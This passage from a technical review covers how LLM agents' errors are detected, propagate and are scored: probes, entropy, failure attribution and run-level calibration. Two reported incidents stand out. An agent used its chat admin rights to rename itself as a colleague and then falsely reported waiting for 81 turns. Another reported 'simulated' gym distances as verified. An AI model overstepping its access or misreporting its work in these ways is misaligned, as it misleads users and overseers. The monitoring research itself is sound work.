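A program can look for missing and unneeded calls before the model begins its reply by reading the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which exists whether or not a call follows. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, gave six models arithmetic tasks, from 20 + 20 to trillion-scale calculations, and factual questions, from the capital of France to facts about invented places. They first made each model answer without tools and labelled a tool necessary if the model failed. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) uses a similar definition, based on whether the model solves the problem consistently in repeated runs. The same task can therefore need a tool for one model but not for another.

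A linear probe on the hidden states of all layers predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. The AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.96 within each difficulty level, so obvious differences between easy and hard tasks do not explain the whole result. If the probe predicts that a tool is necessary and the model answers without one, the program can flag a missing call. Sun and colleagues used the prediction to begin the model's reply with a sentence stating whether it needed a tool. This reduced the number of calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

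In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect unneeded and missing tool calls before the model replied, with AUROCs of about 0.90 to 1.00. They detected wrong argument values after the model had written the call, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90.

The scores are probably near-perfect because the tests were easier than the task an agent faces in practice. In the test for unneeded calls, no prompt came with a suitable tool, so any call was an error and the probe only had to predict whether the model was about to make one. In the test for missing calls, every prompt required a tool. A working agent receives both kinds of prompt without being told which is which.

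### Probes and entropy on agent tasks

Most of these tests use single requests, but an agent makes many calls in a changing situation. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (November 2026), Bhandari and Lingthep tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They used two Qwen2.5 models and the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4.6V-Flash, and tested ordinary runs as well as three hostile settings in which someone tries to mislead the agent.

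The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer, trained on 1,027 records from ordinary runs. The comparison covered 3,836 calls and left out 311 steps with a missing call, because a missing call has no token entropy. The table gives AUROCs for ordinary runs and for the hostile setting where the probe did worst.

| Model | Probe, ordinary | Entropy, ordinary | Probe, hostile | Entropy, hostile |
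|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 9B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.76 |

Average token entropy beat the probe in all 12 combinations of model and setting. On Qwen 14B in the hostile setting shown, the probe was worse than guessing. Most of the gaps could still be due to chance. Of the study's 72 comparisons between the probe and other scores, only six showed statistically significant differences after correction for multiple comparisons, all of them in that Qwen 14B case.

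The test was hard for the probe. It had only 1,027 training records, about 340 per model, and most predictions came from probes trained on a single step number, which had even fewer. The probe also read the hidden state just before the call, while entropy was computed from the call itself, so the probe had to predict a mistake such as a wrong date before the agent wrote it. Healy et al. and Yeats et al. read the call's own tokens, so their better results do not contradict this one. But a probe trained only on ordinary runs may fail when conditions change, while entropy, which needs no training, hardly changed on Qwen 14B.

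### Scoring a closed agent with a small model

Neither entropy nor a probe is available for a closed model that returns only text. Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, get around this by having a small open model, Qwen3-4B, read what the agent has written. They call it a draft model, after a technique in which a small model proposes tokens to speed up a large one. Here it generates nothing. For each token $y_t$ of the agent's text, it supplies the probability $q$ that it would have given that token itself, and

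$$s_t = -\log q(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

is large when the token is surprising. Two further signals are the draft model's entropy and the gap between the log probabilities of its own favourite token and the agent's token.

The method summarises the reasoning and the action separately because entropy behaves differently in the two. In failed steps, entropy was higher than usual during the reasoning but lower than usual in the action. Averaging over the whole step lets these differences cancel out. For each part, the method computes eight statistics of each signal over the last three steps, such as the mean, the maximum and the trend. These statistics and the lengths of the two parts make 50 numbers, which a logistic regression turns into a score.

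Grotov and Malykh trained both models on 10,000 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model that stood in for a closed one. The score predicts whether an action will run without an error, which is a narrower question than whether it is the right action. These are the AUROCs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems:

| Score | What it needs from the agent when in use | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
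| Confidence stated by the agent | Text | 0.57 |
| Draft model without training | Text | 0.61 |
| Average log probability of the last block | Token probabilities | 0.68 |
| Draft model trained on the agent's text, parts pooled | Text | 0.71 |
| The same, parts separate | Text | 0.76 |
| Draft model trained on the agent's token distributions, parts separate | Text | 0.77 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Token probabilities | 0.82 |

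Holistic Trajectory Calibration, discussed later, applies a similar classifier to the agent's own token probabilities. The draft model recovers much of that method's advantage over stated confidence and takes about a tenth of a second per step, but it needs training on suitable text. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from 2024, the draft model scored 0.76 when trained on Claude's runs, 0.69 when trained on Qwen's runs and 0.60 without training.

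Grotov and Malykh tested the score in use by putting a gate between the agent and the computer. If the score fell below a threshold, the gate blocked the action and prompted the agent to plan again.

| | SWE-Bench Verified | DA-Code (data analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that ended in an error | 21% → 15% | 14% → 6% |
| Tokens per task | −14% | −19% |
| Tasks solved | 49% → 44% | 64% → 63% |

On the software problems, the gate prevented errors, but the agent solved fewer tasks. According to the paper, the gate caught 72% of the failing actions and had a false-veto rate of 14%. If that rate is the share of working actions blocked, the gate would block about 15 failing actions and 11 working ones out of every 100. Blocking 72% of the failures would have left an error rate of about 8%, but the actual rate was 15%, so many of the replacement actions presumably failed too.

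An action that ends in an error can still be useful. Programmers often run a test they expect to fail, to confirm that a bug exists, and the error message then helps them fix it. A gate that predicts errors may block such steps. All the figures come from single runs, so part of the five-point drop could be chance.

### Failing code is often written with confidence

The low entropy of failing actions fits other results on code. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of programming tasks. Average token probabilities were mostly above 0.90 whether or not the program passed its tests. In one example, a task required comparing every pair of elements in a list. One program did this and another compared only neighbouring elements and failed, but the model's confidence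 was similar for both.

On BigCodeBench, which involves many software libraries, two models were more confident when they were wrong. CodeLlama's failing programs had an average token probability of 0.956, compared with 0.943 for its passing ones. The gap was wider for the least certain tenth of tokens, which averaged 0.730 in failing programs and 0.602 in passing ones. Although 6.5% of all CodeLlama's programs passed, none of the 10% with the highest confidence did, so accepting only those would have been worse than choosing at random.

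The pattern was less extreme on the two sets of simpler tasks, where confidence was usually slightly higher for passing programs. But the best of 17 uncertainty scores still had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.70. Which score was best depended on the model and the tasks. Unlike a function call, which has a few tokens where a wrong choice matters, a program can be wrong because of how its parts work together, even if each line is a likely continuation of the one before.

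Training models to follow instructions also raised their confidence in failing code. For OpenCoder on one of the simpler sets, the average token probability of failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, while the AUROC of confidence stayed close to 0.5. For DeepSeek-Coder the AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57, so the effect on ranking differed between models.

### Checking the call against the facts

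Some errors are easier to find by looking at the system the call will act on. *StateMirror* (2026) checks a coding agent's proposed call against the actual workspace, including which files exist, which packages are available and which names a module exports. If the call depends on something that is not there, the method classifies it as hallucinated, regardless of the probability the model assigned to it.

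*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) applies written rules to calls that would change a database. In an airline system, a rule may check whether a booking qualifies for cancellation or whether the agent has read a record before changing it. The check only reads data and gives a reason when it rejects a call. On the airline tasks of a standard agent benchmark, such checks recovered a meaningful share of the runs that would otherwise have left wrong data without an error message. However, someone has to write the rules, and a call that books a real seat on the wrong day can satisfy all of them.

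## How does an early error affect the steps that follow?

An agent builds each step on earlier ones, so an early error can affect the rest of the run. Often a later step reuses a wrong fact. If an agent writes down 15 May instead of 14 May as a traveller's departure date, it may then book the airport transfer for the wrong day, and the booking will still match its notes.

A wrong action can also change the environment in ways that correcting the agent's notes would not undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

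Mistakes in the context can make new ones more likely, even when the next step doesn't use the wrong result. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes agents built on small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail.

### A running sum with planted errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) isolates the effect of past mistakes with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to values between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its value and adds it to a running sum.

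A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right value to its previous sum, even if that sum was already wrong. For example, if the sum should be 40 but the model has written 50, and the next word has a value of 7, then 57 counts as correct. The measure therefore doesn't penalise a model for carrying an old error forward.

Five of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model that was 99% accurate on every turn would have had a better than 50% chance of completing 68 turns without one.

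Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which they attribute to context length. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, although the context length stayed the same. They call this additional loss self-conditioning.

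Increasing model size reduced the loss of accuracy over long tasks but not the loss caused by past mistakes. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy also fell as the planted error rate rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a history of mistakes with more mistakes.

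With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Prompting ordinary models to write out their working did not stop earlier errors from lowering later accuracy, and asking models to recheck their earlier sums gave mixed results. Deleting old turns helped, but the task was a running sum, which needs only the latest total, whereas an agent may still need a fact from its first search.

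The evidence from realistic agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They looked for descriptions of repeated mistakes, but an agent could also repeat mistakes because it never revised a single wrong belief.

### Wrong attempts and newer models

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on newer models, though it uses a different task. It gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each solution, and had them solve the problem themselves. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

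| Model | No wrong solution | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, and none on some other problem sets. Weaker models often lost a third or more of theirs, and telling them that the solution was wrong did not restore it. In a puzzle whose answers a program can compare by structure, solutions written after seeing the wrong one were closer to it than solutions written without it.

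Qwen3 models with reasoning withstood earlier wrong answers in the running-sum task, but not earlier wrong solutions to the same problem. This is probably because they could ignore old sums, whereas a failed attempt at the same problem is relevant to the new one. An agent that retries a failed step also has a failed attempt at the same problem in its context.

A model's initial certainty gives limited protection against an early error. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares models' accuracy on the same problems with and without earlier wrong turns, using 50 attempts at each problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rank correlation between the two accuracies was 0.52, and for GPT-4.1 it was 0.13, too low to distinguish from chance. Agreement among samples drawn from a clean context may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will answer after a mistake.

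### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution is the search for the step that made a run fail. The usual target is the decisive error, the earliest wrong step whose correction would have led to success. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the main benchmark, Who&When, which contains 184 failed multi-agent runs on questions that often required web research. Automatically assembled teams produced 126, and hand-built systems produced the other 58 runs, which are longer. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

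Early methods rarely found the exact step. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, puts the best step accuracy at about 14%. By late 2026 it had risen to around 50%, partly because the models improved. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted recent models to find the step. Three other studies added machinery:

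- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, select the most suspicious steps before a language model reads them.
- Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, score steps from a small model's hidden states and attention.
- Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, map how the steps depend on one another.

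| Method | Source | Automatic teams | Hand-built systems | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the whole record at once | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 15% | 7% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | Zheng and colleagues | 52% | 36% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | Zheng and colleagues | 51% | 36% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B, hidden states and attention | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 48% | 34% | – |
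| Qwen3.5-plus, selected steps | Zhang and colleagues | 59% | 31% | 50% |
| GLM-5.2, dependency graphs | Deng and colleagues | – | – | 53% |

These studies used different parts of the benchmark, so small differences between their results mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply only 28 hand-built runs, so each run changes the result by 3.6 points.

Length remains the main difficulty. Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step in 17% of the runs with 33 to 130 steps. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested error attribution on 33 failed deep-research runs with a median length of 39,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 located the earliest harmful passage in 9% of them, and in 15% after further prompts to look for evidence it had not yet read. Raj, Lee and colleagues observe that models tend to settle on the first plausible cause.

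Scores on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, reach 80%, but its runs average only 7.5 steps and each contains one planted error. A model that is simply given the whole record scores about 70%.

The labels in Who&When are also flawed. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 hand-built runs crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The filter had rejected the coordinating agent's request, but the labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to a different agent. A method can therefore match the label without identifying what ended the run.

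### One error, three connected steps

In one Who&When run, a system of agents has to count the films that two rankings have in common. At step 12, a web-browsing agent retrieves a table for one ranking. At step 16, another agent compares the rankings, and at step 19 the system answers five, but the correct number is six.

Deng and colleagues' method first links steps that pass information between them, such as a tool request and its result, or a retrieved value and a calculation that uses it. A language model then marks suspicious steps and traces where their content came from and where it went. In this run, the trace goes from step 12 to step 16 to step 19. The table from step 12 is correct and lists *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, the agent replaces that film in the top ten with *Wonder Woman 1984*, which is eleventh. The error therefore begins at step 16, and step 19 passes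 it on.

When Deng and colleagues removed these links from the final decision but kept the same candidate steps and evidence, the method's step accuracy fell from 53% to 40%.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues obtain similar links from attention weights, without asking a model to describe them. Each step $i$ first gets an error score $S_i$ from its hidden state. If $w_{i,t}$ is the share of attention that a later step $t$ gives to step $i$, the final score is

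$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the later steps' error passes back. Suppose a wrong click scores 0.5 and the only later step, a failed attempt to get back, scores 0.8. With $\gamma=1$ the click's score rises to 1.3 and overtakes the later step, which stays at 0.8. The last step never gets such a bonus, so the formula favours earlier steps in general.

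### Testing a cause by rerunning the agent

A trace of dependencies is still an interpretation of a finished record. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a record alone is not enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. *CausalFlow* (2026) tests for causes more directly by changing a step and rerunning the agent from there.

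A rerun can also succeed by luck, because the agent makes all its later choices afresh. *ReplayRCA* (2026) controls for this with a placebo. It restores the state before step $t$, inserts a replacement action $a'$ and lets the agent continue. It then does the same with the original action $a_t$ and subtracts the second success rate from the first:

$$\text{score}(t,a')=\Pr(\text{success}\mid a')-\Pr(\text{success}\mid a_t)$$

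Applied to the film question, the test might give these invented results:

| Step | Replacement | Success with replacement | Success with original | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Fetch the same table from another page | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 16 | Compare the rankings correctly | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 19 | Answer "six" | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

Step 12 scores 0 because rerunning from there gives the agent a second chance at the comparison, whichever page it uses. Step 19 has the highest score because overwriting the final answer always repairs it, even though this step only carries the error forward. A high score therefore doesn't show where the error began, which is why the definition specifies the earliest step with a high score. Another check is to correct step 16 and let the agent redo step 19. If the agent then answers "six", step 19 had no error of its own.

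Some failures occur only when two steps are wrong. Shah's method divides the responsibility between them by testing combinations of changes. In a simulation where two steps jointly determined the outcome, the method assigned them shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing to a third step.

Replay, like rollouts, is rarely possible once an agent has acted on the outside world. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having a language model judge hypothetical repairs, but the model's judgment again relies on reading the record.

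### Confident steps on a false premise

The answer "five" at step 19 follows correctly from the comparison made at step 16. Its token probability could be close to 1, and a probe for local validity should classify the step as valid. A run can therefore contain one doubtful step followed by a long series of confident steps that are all wrong, like the directions from a wrongly named airport described earlier.

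An error can also lower the scores of later steps. If a wrong tool argument leads to error messages and failed retries, those steps may score lower than the original mistake. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. The lowest-scoring step in a run may therefore be a consequence of the error rather than its source.

Errors usually start early, so many later steps can inherit them. In Wang and colleagues' sample of 95 failed runs, the typical Who&When run went wrong 18% of the way through. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 coding-agent runs in *Failure as a Process* and found that failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until recovery was impossible. The failing steps in the reasoning chains described earlier came much later, but they mark the point where recovery became impossible rather than the first error.

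The record of a run often contains evidence against an error before the failure becomes visible. Wang and colleagues found such evidence in 68 of the 95 runs, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents changed their plans, they typically changed the next action and kept the wrong belief. Claude annotated these runs, and the study reports no human check of the annotations.

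### When errors do not spread

A sample of only failed runs cannot show how often agents recover from errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in successful and failed runs on computer and web tasks and found that agents corrected 725 of them without help. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake on the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

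The typical recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the longest took 78 steps. On desktop tasks that were difficult for all three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 44% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%.

Correcting only some errors was not associated with more success than correcting none. Agents completed 60% of the tasks where they corrected every error, 18% where they corrected only some, and 21% where they corrected none. Easier tasks may partly explain the higher rate for full correction, since their errors are probably fewer and simpler to fix.

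An error can also be harmless because later steps do not depend on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that planted errors in a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. In 45% of cases the model reached the right answer without addressing the error, in 27% it corrected the error, and in 28% the error led to a wrong answer. The last figure was 43% under a simpler rule for classifying the outcomes, so the rates depend heavily on the rule used.

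Tool errors are easier to notice because they usually produce a message, but the right response varies. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), an agent should repeat the call if the connection dropped, change the argument if the message names a faulty value, and stop and report the problem to the user if it lacks permission. No single response is correct for every missing file.

Past mistakes in the context can also affect retries. *Feedback That Backfires* cites earlier work in which retries failed more often when the failed attempt was still in the context, but deleting the attempt also removes the information about what went wrong. The paper's alternative is to stop the model from repeating the exact call that failed. This would be a mistake after a dropped connection, when the same call is likely to work the second time.

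## Can scores for single steps be combined into a score for the whole run?

A user who delegates a task wants to know the chance that the whole run succeeds. The simplest estimate multiplies the step scores. If an agent books a trip in twenty steps, each with a 0.95 chance of being right, the product is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. The product is correct if every score is accurate, the steps succeed or fail independently, and a single failed step always ruins the run. Agent runs often violate all three conditions.

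Small errors in the step scores compound over a run. If each of 20 steps had a score of 0.95, multiplying the scores would give the run a 36% chance of success. If the true chance per step were 0.90, the run would succeed only 12% of the time.

### Calibrated steps, miscalibrated runs

Even perfectly calibrated step scores can combine into the wrong score for the whole run, as Lin and colleagues show with a coin. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a score of 0.5 per step is calibrated. Multiplying the scores gives 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. Now suppose step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails. The step scores are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

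For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the missing information is the correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes:

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two steps each succeed with probability 0.9 and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855, while multiplying the two rates gives 0.81. The error is small for two such steps because the true value must lie between 0.80 and 0.90. But a run of twenty steps, each with a success rate of 0.95, could succeed anywhere between 0% and 95% of the time, depending on how the failures overlap.

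### The exact rule and its price

Multiplication is exact if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. With $Y_t=1$ if step $t$ succeeds, the chance that all $T$ steps succeed is

$$R=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(Y_t=1\mid Y_1=\dots=Y_{t-1}=1)$$

In the example, the second factor is 0.95 instead of 0.90, because more than half of step 2's failures occur in runs that had already failed at step 1. The product is then 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, as before.

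Lin and colleagues derive how far the conditional chance $q_k$ of step $k$ lies from its ordinary success rate $p_k$:

$$q_k=p_k+\rho_k\,\sigma_k\sqrt{\frac{F_k}{1-F_k}},\qquad \sigma_k=\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

Here $F_k$ is the chance that at least one step before $k$ failed, and $\rho_k$, called the prefix coupling, is the correlation between success at step $k$ and an error-free record up to that point. The factor that contains $F_k$ is 0.33 when 90% of runs are still free of errors and 3 when only 10% are, so a coupling too weak to matter in a short run can matter in a long one. The conditional chances also become harder to estimate at later steps, because only runs with no earlier error provide data. If the conditional chance of success is 0.95 at every step, about 377 of 1,000 labelled runs would reach step 20 without an error.

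The result also depends on what "success" means for a step. In the coin example, a step succeeds if it meets its own goal. Success could instead mean that the run can still succeed, which is close to the recoverability that researchers estimate with rollouts. Under that definition, the second coin example is no longer a counterexample. If step 1 meets its goal on heads, step 2 is bound to fail, so no run can still succeed after step 1. The correct score for step 1 is then 0, and so is the product.

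But nobody can observe this kind of success while the agent is running, and estimating it is the same problem as estimating the outcome of the whole run. Local success is easier to check, but the recovery studies described earlier found that agents often repair a failed step, so local success doesn't determine the outcome.

### How strongly do steps depend on each other?

Lin and colleagues first tested chains of four unrelated questions from mathematics and trivia sets. The model's stated confidences had calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers, and their product had errors of 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. They found signs of correlated errors in only one of four conditions, where the model solved mathematics problems in a shared context. The correlation there was 0.089, with a 95% interval that barely excluded zero (0.023 to 0.159). In that condition, overconfidence shifted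 the product by 0.468, while dependence between errors shifted it by only 0.048. For short chains of separate questions, correcting the step scores is therefore more urgent than modelling the dependence between steps.

They found stronger dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent finds and moves objects in up to 50 steps. The simulator includes a planner that gives the shortest remaining route to the goal, so every step has an exact label. Each model played the same games several times, so they could measure coupling within a game and exclude the effect of some games being harder. The table gives the prefix coupling under three definitions of a correct step, with 95% intervals.

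| A step is correct if it | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| does not move away from the goal | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
| is an action the simulator allows | 0.18 (0.12 to 0.24) | 0.27 (0.20 to 0.33) |
| moves closer to the goal | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.48) | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.40) |

The coupling is positive under the two stricter definitions, as expected if agents build on earlier mistakes or if mistakes in the context make new ones more likely (self-conditioning). Even the weak coupling under the most lenient definition matters over many steps. Among Qwen's runs that lasted 20 steps, 62% had no wrong step, but multiplying the steps' measured success rates gives 49%. At 50 steps, the figures are 27% and 14%. Because the calculation uses measured success rates, overconfidence doesn't contribute to the gap.

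Whether a run contains a wrong step also doesn't determine whether it succeeds. The published figures imply that about 68 of Qwen's 249 failed runs had no wrong step under the lenient definition. In those runs, the agent never moved away from the goal but ran out of steps before reaching it. About 20 runs succeeded despite a wrong step.

### Asking for the chance of success at each step

An agent can also state the chance that the whole run will succeed, which avoids combining scores. Lin and colleagues asked the agent for this number at every step and compared it with a baseline that used only the step number. They also tested the product of the confidences the agent had stated for each step so far. The table shows AUROCs for predicting the final outcome. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require several searches.

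| Task and model | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On ALFWorld, the step number was clearly a better predictor than the stated chance of success. Successful runs end early and failing ones continue to the limit, partly because harder tasks take longer, so a run that is still going at step 40 is probably failing. Llama's stated chance was worse than guessing. On HotpotQA, Qwen's small advantage over the step number could be noise. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs averaged only 2.7 steps, so the step number was useless (0.495). Both of Gemini's signals ranked runs better, though they were far worse calibrated than the baseline.

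The errors in stated confidence also change during a run. On ALFWorld, Qwen's stated chance that the run would succeed was on average 0.12 too low over the first ten steps and 0.42 too high over the last ten, while its confidence in single steps was too low throughout. Calibrating one kind of confidence would therefore not calibrate the other, and a calibration error averaged over all steps can hide large errors in opposite directions.

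Correcting the scores afterwards can improve calibration without making them useful. For Llama, using labelled runs to map the stated chances to new values reduced the calibration error from 0.65 to almost zero. It did so by giving nearly every step the same value, about 0.11, the share of all steps that came from successful runs. Like Method C in the opening example, the corrected score could not rank runs (AUROC 0.498).

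### First, last, lowest or average

Most simple alternatives to the product use one turn's score or average the scores of all turns. Oh and colleagues relate these rules to the sum of the uncertainties in the user's request, every action and every observation. If uncertainty is a negative log probability, this sum is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Using only the agent's most uncertain action, or averaging over its actions, gives a value no higher than this sum and leaves out the uncertainty in what users and tools return.

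Average log probability, entropy and stated confidence predicted failure poorly for GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. On telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply late in failed runs than in successful ones.

Bouchard and Chauhan compared the rules more systematically in August 2026. They ran five models on four datasets: retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, and multi-turn tool-use tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. For each turn, they computed three scores from the tokens of the agent's tool call or message: the product of the token probabilities, their geometric mean and a score based on entropy. To score the whole run, they tried using the first turn's score, the last, the lowest and the mean. This gave 240 combinations of score,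 rule, model and dataset.

Of the 240 AUROCs, 91 were below 0.5, which means failed runs tended to get higher confidence than successful ones. Many of these could be noise, but 21 had a 95% interval entirely below 0.5, and 15 of those 21 were on telecom tasks.

Changing only the rule for combining step scores can reverse a result. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the product of token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.725 when averaged over turns and 0.228 when taken from the first turn. Reversing the first-turn score would raise its AUROC to 0.772, but a user would need labelled runs to know to do this. On the same tasks, the first-turn score had an AUROC of 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.64 for Qwen2.5-7B, so reversing it for those models would make it worse than chance.

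No rule for combining step scores worked in every case. Using the lowest geometric mean of any turn as the run's score gave a result of 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on retail tasks but 0.24 on telecom tasks. The best fixed choice across the three τ²-bench datasets was to use the last turn's product, which averaged 0.53. Choosing the best score and rule for each model and dataset after seeing the results would have raised the average to 0.62.

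### Weights, sampled paths and trained models

SAUP, a method from 2025, gives each step a weight that depends on the situation. Bouchard and Chauhan give its formula as

$$U_{\text{run}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(W_nU_n)^2}$$

where $U_n$ is the uncertainty of step $n$ and $W_n$ its weight. Suppose three steps have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With all weights at 1, the score is 0.47, higher than the mean of 0.33 because squaring emphasises the largest value. If the third step only chose the wording of a greeting and had a weight of 0.25, the score would fall to 0.14. The method therefore assumes that the weights reflect which steps matter. Its learned version needs training examples labelled by situation.

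Bouchard and Chauhan had no such labels, so they tested simplified versions of SAUP that set the weights by a step's position, how far the conversation had drifted from the task and how much each result differed from the action. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.434 on τ²-bench, compared with 0.426 without weights. The weights made almost no difference, but this wasn't a test of SAUP itself.

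UProp, also from 2025, tries to isolate the uncertainty that comes from what the model does not know. According to Lin and colleagues, it uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity would reduce uncertainty about another:

$$I(\theta;a_{1:T}\mid s_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(\theta;a_t\mid h_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the unknown factors, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ for the history before it and $s_0$ for the starting state. The sum is exact and does not require independent steps. To estimate each term, the method samples alternative paths and compares the actions they lead to. It therefore needs an agent that can safely try several paths. Like semantic entropy, it misses a false belief that the model holds every time.

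Holistic Trajectory Calibration learns how to combine the signals instead of using a fixed formula. It summarises the whole run as a set of features, from broad trends across steps to the stability of individual steps, and a simple model converts these into a probability of success. It can learn from its training data how steps depend on one another, but it assumes that new runs resemble the labelled runs it was trained on.

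None of these methods explicitly models recovery. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), whose method Lin and colleagues describe, do so by treating the run as a series of moves between a few states. Suppose an agent that is on track has a 10% chance of finishing the task at each step and a 10% chance of getting into trouble, and otherwise stays on track. An agent in trouble has a 30% chance of getting back on track and a 20% chance of failing for good, and otherwise stays in trouble. The chances of eventual success, $r_1$ on track and $r_2$ in trouble, satisfy

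$$r_1=0.1+0.8\,r_1+0.1\,r_2,\qquad r_2=0.3\,r_1+0.5\,r_2$$

which gives 71% on track and 43% in trouble. The assumption is that the next move depends only on the current state. An agent that got into trouble because of a wrong date in its notes may not fit this, since it can seem back on track while the date is still wrong.

### Graphs for one agent and for several

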